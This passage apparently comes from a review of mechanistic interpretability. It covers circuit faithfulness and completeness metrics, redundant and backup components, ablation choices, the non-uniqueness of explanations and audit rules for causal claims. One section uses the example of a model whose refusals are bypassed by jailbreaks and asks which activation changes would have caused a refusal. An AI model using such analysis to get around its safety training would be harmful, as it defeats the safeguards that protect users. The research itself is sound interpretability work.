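Here m(M) is the measure for the full model, m(C) is the measure with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the measure with everything ablated. If m(M) is 3.5, m(∅) is 0.5 and m(C) is 2.9, the faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. A circuit that does the task better than the full model has a faithfulness above 1.

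Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that some researchers look for the parts that help a model perform a task, so for them a higher score is better. Others want every part that affects the task, including parts that make performance worse, so for them the ideal score is exactly 1. The benchmark reports a separate figure for each aim and calculates both from circuits of ten sizes, so that the comparison does not depend on a single choice of *k*.

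### The indirect-object circuit and its three tests

The standard definitions come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The paper traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Three of these heads, called "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output.

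To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations from similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The averages keep the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name appears twice. (They left the MLP layers alone throughout, so the circuit is an account of the attention heads only.) With F standing for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and "∖" for removal, their three criteria are:

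- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for *every* subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is *some* set K of other circuit components for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness requires that removing the same components from the circuit and from the model has a similar effect on both. If removing some heads ruins the circuit's performance but hardly affects the model's, the circuit must be missing other parts of the model that can do the same job. Minimality requires that removing each component changes the circuit's performance in at least one case, even if only after other components have been removed.

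The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, so it retained 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. The completeness test was harder to run because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. Then they searched for bad subsets and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. They also built a simpler circuit that omits several types of head. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but even removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete.

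Later work often uses a cheaper test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit itself, leaves the rest of the model running, and computes

[m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

This measure is also called completeness, although its ideal value is 0, at which the model without the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated. It requires one removal instead of millions, but it can miss omissions that the 2022 definition would detect.

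### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a model computes y = a OR b, where a and b are components that are both active, and ablation sets a component to 0. The output is 1. Ablating either component alone leaves it at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though ablating them together changes the output to 0. Gradients have the same problem, because the rule written as arithmetic is y = a + b − ab, so the slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is active.

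A ranking puts both components, *a* and *b*, at the bottom, tied with components that do nothing. If *k* is small, the circuit will contain neither and will fail its test. A program that prunes one component at a time does better. It can delete *a* because nothing changes, but it must then keep *b* because deleting that too would change the output. If it had started with *b*, it would have kept *a*, so which component survives depends on the order of the search.

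Like the heat-only circuit for the copper rod, {b} is sufficient and perfectly faithful but incomplete. It would be wrong to conclude that a plays no part or that the model needs b, because a is also active and would produce the output without b. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues reveals the omission by removing b from both the circuit and the model. The empty circuit then outputs 0, while the model still has a and outputs 1.

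Other ways of combining two components behave differently:

| Rule | Output with both active | Output with one ablated | Faithfulness of a circuit with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a AND b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | ½ |

With AND, ablating either component destroys the output, so both get high scores and pruning keeps both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes "noising", which damages one component in a normal run, from "denoising", which repairs one component in a damaged run. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Denoising one component at a time misses both halves of an AND, just as noising one at a time misses both halves of an OR.

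In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse circuits built from these three kinds of combination. They find that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every connection that feeds an AND or a sum, but only one of those that feed each OR. Rewarding a circuit for being both faithful and small therefore favours leaving out the other connections to each OR. They propose searching by both noising and denoising, then comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to an AND, those found only by denoising belong to an OR, and those found by both belong to a sum. The two searches need matching thresholds, or parts of a sum will end up in the wrong group.

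Top-*k* selection can also miss a large total effect made up of many small ones, because it can drop each one for being small. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ablated 288 attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B one at a time. None changed the model's preference for the right answer by more than 0.12 nats, a unit of log-probability. But ablating 24 of them together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

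The completeness test that takes less compute detects the missing component in a plain OR. If the rule is a OR b and the circuit is {b}, removing the circuit leaves a in place, so the output stays at 1 and the score is 1 when it should be 0. But suppose the rule is (a OR b) AND c, all three components are active, and the circuit is {b, c}. The circuit reproduces the output, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing b and c together changes the output to 0, so its completeness score is also ideal, even though the circuit omits a, which does the same job as b. Only the more demanding test detects the omission, when it removes b and keeps c.

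### Backup components

GPT-2 small contains something close to an OR. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name to the output, and the eight with the largest direct effect became known as backup name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that dropout cannot be the whole reason, because in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, knocking out one attention layer still causes another to have a larger effect.

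Compensation is usually partial, so single ablations still reveal many of the main components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70% from the Hydra research, which would leave about 30% of a component's effect visible. The backups are easy to miss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and zero ablation effect, so no score computed from only those three quantities can separate them.

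To address this, they measure each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known main components, and rank components by how much the effect grows. On the indirect-object task, removing the three name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. The new ranking placed a known backup head above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Adding the heads identified this way to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

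The method requires the main components as input, and when Gong and colleagues supplied other sets of heads whose removal did similar damage, it no longer found the backups. It also tests candidates one at a time, so the OR problem can recur among the backups. If a model computes p OR b₁ OR b₂ and we remove p, ablating either backup alone changes nothing because the other still works, so both score zero. The documented backups in GPT-2 small are evidently not such perfect substitutes for one another, since the method did find them.

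Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge, and located the one or two neurons that carry about half of each model's verdict. Then they moved those neurons gradually from their normal values to the values for the opposite answer. The contributions of most other components changed in nearly a straight line from the start, whereas components that switched on only after a failure should have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were "counterweights" that oppose the main neurons all the time. Weakening the main neurons weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

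The straight line holds only within the range of normal activations. The proportions may not carry over to other parts of a model, since most of the 81 components were candidates because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". But the dispute matters for what a circuit diagram can leave out. If the omitted component is an idle backup, it is false that nothing else could do this. If it is a counterweight, it is also false that nothing else is affecting the output, even in a model that nobody has ablated.

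### What the ablation puts in a component's place

Whether a component counts as part of a circuit can depend on what replaces its output when it is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this in a tiny network whose correct algorithm they know. At each position in a string, the network reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another string therefore changes nothing, so the connection is not in the circuit. If the value is replaced with zero instead, the position information is lost and the connection counts as part of the circuit. Both results are correct, because the first ablation shows how the network distinguishes one string from another,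 and the second also shows what it needs to work at all.

The indirect-object circuit's score also depends on the method. It was 87% under the original method, but Miller and colleagues got a median well over 100% by ablating connections instead of whole components. Using activations from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher figures than averaging first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many individual prompts.

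In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons in two of its layers that seemed to matter most when set to zero, then measured the effect of ablating each of their 4,096 subsets. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of ablating several neurons together was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. Setting the same 12 to zero cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

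The model relies on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city. When Yavuz gave them the values they have on *other* capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations are nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. The model's reliance on them therefore doesn't show that they help it recall capitals.

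### Every subset of twelve neurons

A demonstration by the AI company Goodfire prompted Yavuz's other experiment. In the demonstration, a large model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", but removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz studied different neurons in three smaller models to find out how many neurons such an effect needs and whether others could produce it.

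The questions take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") into a run on the full question, and counted how often the model came to prefer the intermediate answer. Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. For each question, Yavuz again tested all 4,096 subsets:

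| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

A claim that a particular group of 12 neurons flips the answer is usually true, but that particular group is usually not necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, a researcher could have reported either of two separate groups. Separate groups were more common when the model had been unsure to begin with, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin and 4 of 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern should be tested again.

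Because Yavuz checked every combination of the 12 neurons, the search supports some negative conclusions that a top-*k* circuit cannot. In the nine confident cases without separate groups, no two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 can each flip the answer to that question, subject to rounding error in the computations. This conclusion needs no closure assumption about the 12, but it does not cover the thousands of other neurons.

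### Circuits that beat the model, and scores that pick the worse circuit

Gao and Gao mainly study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They showed a model a dozen sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant, and asked it to label another. In Qwen3-4B they identified 189 of the 1,152 attention heads as the circuit. At the point where the model produces its answer, they replaced the outputs of the other 963 heads with those heads' outputs from a similar prompt.

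The circuit preferred the right answer more strongly than the whole model did. The preference rose by 0.89 nats from 0.55 with one set of labels, and by 1.26 from 1.14 with another. Random sets of the same size did worse than the intact model. Gao and Gao attribute the circuit's improvement to the omission of late heads that, on balance, reduce the preference. The circuit's faithfulness is about 2.3 in both cases by the formula of Mueller and colleagues, with the model with no heads kept as the empty circuit.

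This is strong evidence that the 189 heads can do the job at that point in the prompt, and equally strong evidence that other components affect it too. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that nothing else in those layers is needed for performance. It isn't complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because the model and the circuit differ by 0.89 nats even with no heads removed from the circuit. The result also depends on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao tested an earlier version with 67 heads, using averages from ordinary text as the replacements, the circuit lost the ability entirely and did no better than a random set of heads.

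Faithfulness scores can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same program had found for the same task. They scored faithfulness by how closely each circuit matched the full model's output probabilities, then checked which circuit more often gave the model's actual answer on new prompts. Across four tasks in trained language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the program.

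When the replacement values came from other prompts, the mistakes were usually small, lowering agreement by 1 or 2 percentage points on average. Setting components to zero was far worse. In a separate test on circuits for choosing a later year, Geng and colleagues made the alternatives by editing a known circuit. Zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, which lowered agreement by an average of 26 points.

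Their yardstick also relies on ablation, and a circuit that gives the same answers as the model need not use the same mechanism. Some disagreement between the score and the yardstick is expected, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. But a follow-up experiment suggests that near-ties don't explain all of it. Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked the wrong way round and restored the normal values of some omitted connections, leaving the circuits unchanged. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The kept components had been receiving abnormal inputs, and the score partly measured how well they worked with those inputs.

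### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports the conclusion that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's score on the chosen measure, on average, when everything outside the circuit is replaced by the chosen kind of value. The test runs prove this for the prompts used, and it extends to new prompts from the same source with an error that depends on the sample size. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such experiments don't show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

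The score does not show that the behaviour needs the circuit, that each part of the circuit is necessary, or that the omitted parts are inactive. It also can't show that the circuit is the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that have perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task but overlap by only 4.1%. A result for one replacement value doesn't extend to the worst case, which would require a proof covering every value the omitted parts could take.

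Circuit researchers can reply that careful studies test more than faithfulness. They also compare the circuit with random groups of parts, try it on new inputs and check what happens when it is removed, and each of these tests rules something out.

A random control rules out that any group of the same size would work. When Khadka replaced the circuits for seven behaviours with random ones of the same size, faithfulness fell to zero every time. But a random draw is unlikely to include another high-scoring group, which is the more serious alternative to a circuit. Yavuz's capital-city neurons also easily outperformed their random control, and only a test with values from other questions showed that they carried nothing specific.

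Transfer tests provide better evidence about inputs than about components. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the subsets that worked best on one wording also worked best on others, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. On different questions, the same neurons had little effect, typically moving the margin by 9% to 18% of its size, compared with more than 150% on their own question. This is good evidence that the groups are specific to their questions and do not depend on the exact wording. However, trying new prompts does not test the omitted components, and the capital-city neurons also passed their transfer test.

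Removal tests come closest to addressing necessity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. This rules out a backup that could perform the whole task independently under that ablation. It shows that the model needs something in the circuit, but the test would miss a component like a in the rule (a OR b) AND c. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends combining removal with restoration, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, and calls this a practical step towards closing the gap between sufficiency and necessity.

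A stricter version of the removal test is to search for a replacement circuit after removing the first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent whether something is alive. After finding a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in each model, the researchers deleted its connections and repeated the search on what was left. The new circuits had faithfulness near zero. This makes it unlikely that there is a strong, compact backup that the same search could find on the same kind of prompt. As the researchers acknowledge, a backup could still be spread over a much larger set of connections, or appear only with different data or a different measure of success.

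## From a circuit that works to the mechanism the model uses

Suppose a circuit has passed all of these tests. The argument for calling it *the* mechanism then goes like this:

1. This circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.
2. No other explanation reproduces it equally well.
3. Therefore this circuit is the mechanism that the model uses.

Experiments can establish the first premise. The second is a closure assumption about explanations instead of components. If the assumption covers every possible explanation, the argument is valid, because the model's real mechanism reproduces its behaviour and would be an equally good rival if it were different from the circuit. If the assumption covers only the explanations already compared, the real mechanism may not be among them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the more usual position, in which researchers have found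 a real causal pathway but cannot tell whether it is sufficient or just one of several that produce the behaviour together.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can check the second premise by brute force if a network has only a few neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

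They ran every possible circuit in the network without the other neurons and connections, and 85 made no mistakes. Then they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and counted the interpretations that were consistent with the activations. The average circuit had 536, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.

A neuron can match several gates, depending on which activations we count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. If we count activations above ½ as on, the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only those above 1½, it is an AND gate. Either label can be part of a consistent explanation if the labels of the later neurons fit it.

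Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if intervening on those neurons changed the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful placements between them. This is better evidence against the second premise than the number of circuits, because circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately among the 85, while the two algorithms have different steps and are therefore rival explanations.

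As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. But training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger and also learns many more tasks, so it isn't clear which trend matters more.

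Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. For language models, there are only individual examples, such as the two circuits for the indirect-object task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which barely overlap, and the separate groups of neurons that Yavuz found.

Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. But better tests can help. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whether an explanation is identifiable depends on which questions researchers ask about the network and how flexible they let the explanations be. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings,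 only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so nobody can tell them apart without a magnet.

Some conclusions hold even when several explanations remain. If all of them include a certain neuron, for example, then that neuron is part of the mechanism whichever of them is right. Similarly, we saw earlier that one can show a feature is necessary to a decision without listing every reason for the decision. But this reasoning requires ruling out explanations that omit the neuron. For a network with six hidden neurons, one can list every explanation and check, but for a language model one normally has only the few that a search happened to find.

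### One model, 15,840 analyses

Auditors face this problem in practice. Two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software may write incompatible reports if they choose different but defensible settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this would happen if a company used circuits in its documentation under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and it gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. The passages Mahale quotes do not mention circuits, but circuits are one obvious source of technical evidence.

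Mahale varied seven choices when searching for a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, including the method of scoring connections, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard and 8,279 did not.

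A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). If *n꜀* is the number of settings that gave statement *c*, and N is the total, the probability that two settings give different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This came to 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have been much above 89%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour is in early layers and distributed. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is in late layers and sparse.

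These two statements contradict each other, but the analyses behind them may disagree less. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was the early, distributed one. So most of the conflict is between very large circuits and smaller ones, which someone who read only the two filings could not know. A small circuit might keep a few strong connections in late layers, while a large one also includes thousands of weaker ones in early layers.

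Mahale therefore repeated the comparison with some of the choices held fixed:

| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All settings | 73.2% |
| Same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |

Standardising any one choice would not solve the problem. Even in the last comparison, more than a quarter of pairs conflicted, and that average is lowered by the very large circuits, which never did. At each size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs gave different versions of the full statement.

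The circuits were not arbitrary. Among circuits of equal size, the full statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. (The comparison across all sizes came out the other way, with 67.7% for random sets, but Mahale attributes this to the mix of sizes.)

Mahale proposes a rule for when such a statement is fit to file. The analyst first lists every setting that a competent person could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The analyst then runs all the settings and finds π*, the share that gives the most common statement. For a tolerance α, the statement is fit to file if

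π* ≥ 1 − α

The analyst also reports F, how often each setting failed to give a circuit, and how the results change within groups such as circuits of one size. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered requires 80% of settings to agree, but only 41.1% did. Only 72.9% agreed even on a much vaguer explanation for an affected person, which had two possible versions.

A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which settings are right, but the rule tests only whether analyses agree. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component, so they always give the same statement and would pass, even though they provide no information about the model. Passing should therefore be a minimum requirement, and a regulator would also have to stop companies from listing only the settings whose analyses agree.

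The figures come from one model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat the work on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet done so. More than half of the settings gave no circuit, and these failures were spread very unevenly across the four measures of success, so one measure accounts for 52% of the results instead of 25%.

### Different circuits, possibly the same mechanism

Two months earlier, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what such differences mean. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted three circuits for each model and word set, 75 in total.

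The circuits looked different but mostly worked on each other's words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other circuits' test data as on its own. Connections that appeared for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five sets of words recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

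To check that their method could find a difference when there was one, the researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules. The networks copied from the prompt when given one cue and looked the answer up in a memorised table when given another. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks trained to have them.

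The copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The most direct evidence of a shared mechanism came from the full models. When the researchers moved internal activations from a run with words of one frequency band into a run with words of another, the answer followed the moved activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This supports the claim that a model handles rare and common words the same way, but it does not compare circuits.

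Mahale considered whether the 7,561 circuits might also be versions of one mechanism, and rejected the idea because they got different examples right. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), which would give a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, with a kappa of 0.015.

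This does not settle the dispute, because Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero between circuits for the same band, despite raw agreement of 78% to 93% across all pairs in the larger models. They interpreted this as a sign that the remaining errors vary from one extraction to the next. One would expect a low kappa from different mechanisms, but also from a single mechanism with different minor damage in each circuit.

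How well the circuits perform also matters. Mahale's smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. They don't meet the first premise of the argument, so they aren't rival explanations of the behaviour. Mahale ranked connections using gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method of this type on the copying task, its circuits kept 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while circuits of the same size from step-by-step pruning kept 79% to 99%.

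Deciding between the two interpretations would require varying both the words and the analysis settings on the same model and task, and discarding every circuit that fails to reproduce the behaviour. If the remaining circuits still led to conflicting statements, the next step would be to compare their internal activations and test them on prompts where the proposed mechanisms predict different answers. If the circuits gave the same answers on those prompts and their activations could replace one another, they would probably be versions of one mechanism, and the statements would be too sensitive to detail. If their answers diverged as predicted, the circuits would implement different mechanisms.

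That would still not show whether the intact model has several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues say researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to find out.

The answer may also vary between tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Some failures may reflect weak circuits, since the circuits came from a gradient-based ranking, but the result counts against assuming that circuits for one task are interchangeable.

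### Association, intervention and counterfactual

These disputes are hard to settle partly because the same experiment can seem to answer several different questions. Pearl's ladder separates three kinds of question. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
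|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer. | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions. | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run. | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

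On the causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents some other concept that affects both. Intervening on the activations can rule that out. But even if the intervention raises the average rate of refusal, that does not show it would have stopped a particular jailbreak, since it could make refusal more likely on most prompts and less likely on a few.

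Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in a person, because researchers can run the same prompt again with one change. If they specify which activations to change and what values to give them, the second run shows what would have happened. The test is harder when the change is described as a concept, as in "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" Many different sets of activations might fit that description, and they might not all cause a refusal. Joshi and colleagues note that a counterfactual needs a model of what stays fixed, and they leave open when swapping activations meets this requirement.

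Published claims often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. Saying that a layer "encodes" honesty could mean only that a probe can detect honesty there, or that the model uses the layer to be honest. The study therefore measures how easily claims could mislead readers more than how many findings are wrong.

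### From information to organisation

Researchers can also intervene successfully on a component without knowing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process of identifying a mechanism into steps that neuroscientists learned to keep separate.

After establishing that information is present in a system, the next step is to ask whether the system uses it. The earlier warning about probes applies to brains too. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

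Even if an intervention shows that the system uses the information, the component's role may be unclear. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other regions, so it did not isolate what the silenced region does. Attention heads that compensate for an ablated head cause a similar difficulty. To establish a component's role, researchers need to state what operation it performs and predict what else an intervention on it should and should not change. For instance, a component that detects harmful requests and one that merely makes apologetic words more likely might both increase refusals, but only the first should also affect the model's answer when asked whether a request is harmful.

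The last step is to find out how the roles fit together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. If researchers briefly silence one side, its activity soon recovers. If they silence both, the activity does not recover before the movement is due. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing one side alone would have shown little about this organisation.

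Hu and colleagues cite research in which a model's algorithm stayed much the same across training while the components that carried it out changed. The copying circuits are a similar case. Their shared connections involve many attention heads of a known type, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of this type belonged to the part that every band shared. "The model copies by matching an earlier pattern" is therefore a better-supported conclusion than any one list of connections. But a higher-level description isn't always unique, as the two algorithms for XOR showed.

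### Stating the assumptions

Two contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, like those mentioned earlier, can both pass peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair. A third paper later found that they were partly right but could not be compared directly because the experiments used different methods.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that authors should say in advance what has to be true for their evidence to single out a mechanism. For experiments that swap activations, they list three such assumptions:

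- The circuit includes every causal pathway.
- The swap does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest.

A high faithfulness score does not test the second assumption, because the effect may have travelled through the dormant pathway. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a model's activations along the supposedly correct direction had the expected effect, but so did changing them along a direction at right angles to it.

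Lin and Liu examined ten papers, chosen to represent different methods, to see how common the omission is. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more partly did so. Even if the sample had been random, about a quarter of all papers could still have such a section. Because the sample was not random and no second person checked it, the result shows only that prominent papers can lack one.

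A larger audit of 30 papers adds less than its size suggests. Two people classified the papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated section, but an abstract would be unlikely to show whether a paper had one. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. They agreed little on how far the papers disclosed assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

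A paper without such a section may still have addressed the problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, seriously tested the first assumption, whatever they called it, by searching for subsets of heads that would expose an incomplete circuit.

Under the rule that Lin and Liu propose, a paper would:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
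3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or state what finding would count against it;
5. explain what would remain of the conclusion if the assumptions failed.

The practice comes from econometrics, where it has clarified disputes over causes without ending them. One objection is that authors would soon fill the section with standard phrases. Lin and Liu accept the risk and want reviewers to look for real tests. Lan and colleagues likewise warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The fifth requirement is probably the hardest to meet with standard phrases, because it requires authors to name a weaker conclusion they would still defend.

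### Using an explanation that is not unique

Many researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that a circuit is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has had successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, and adding a certain direction to a model's activations can make it refuse requests.

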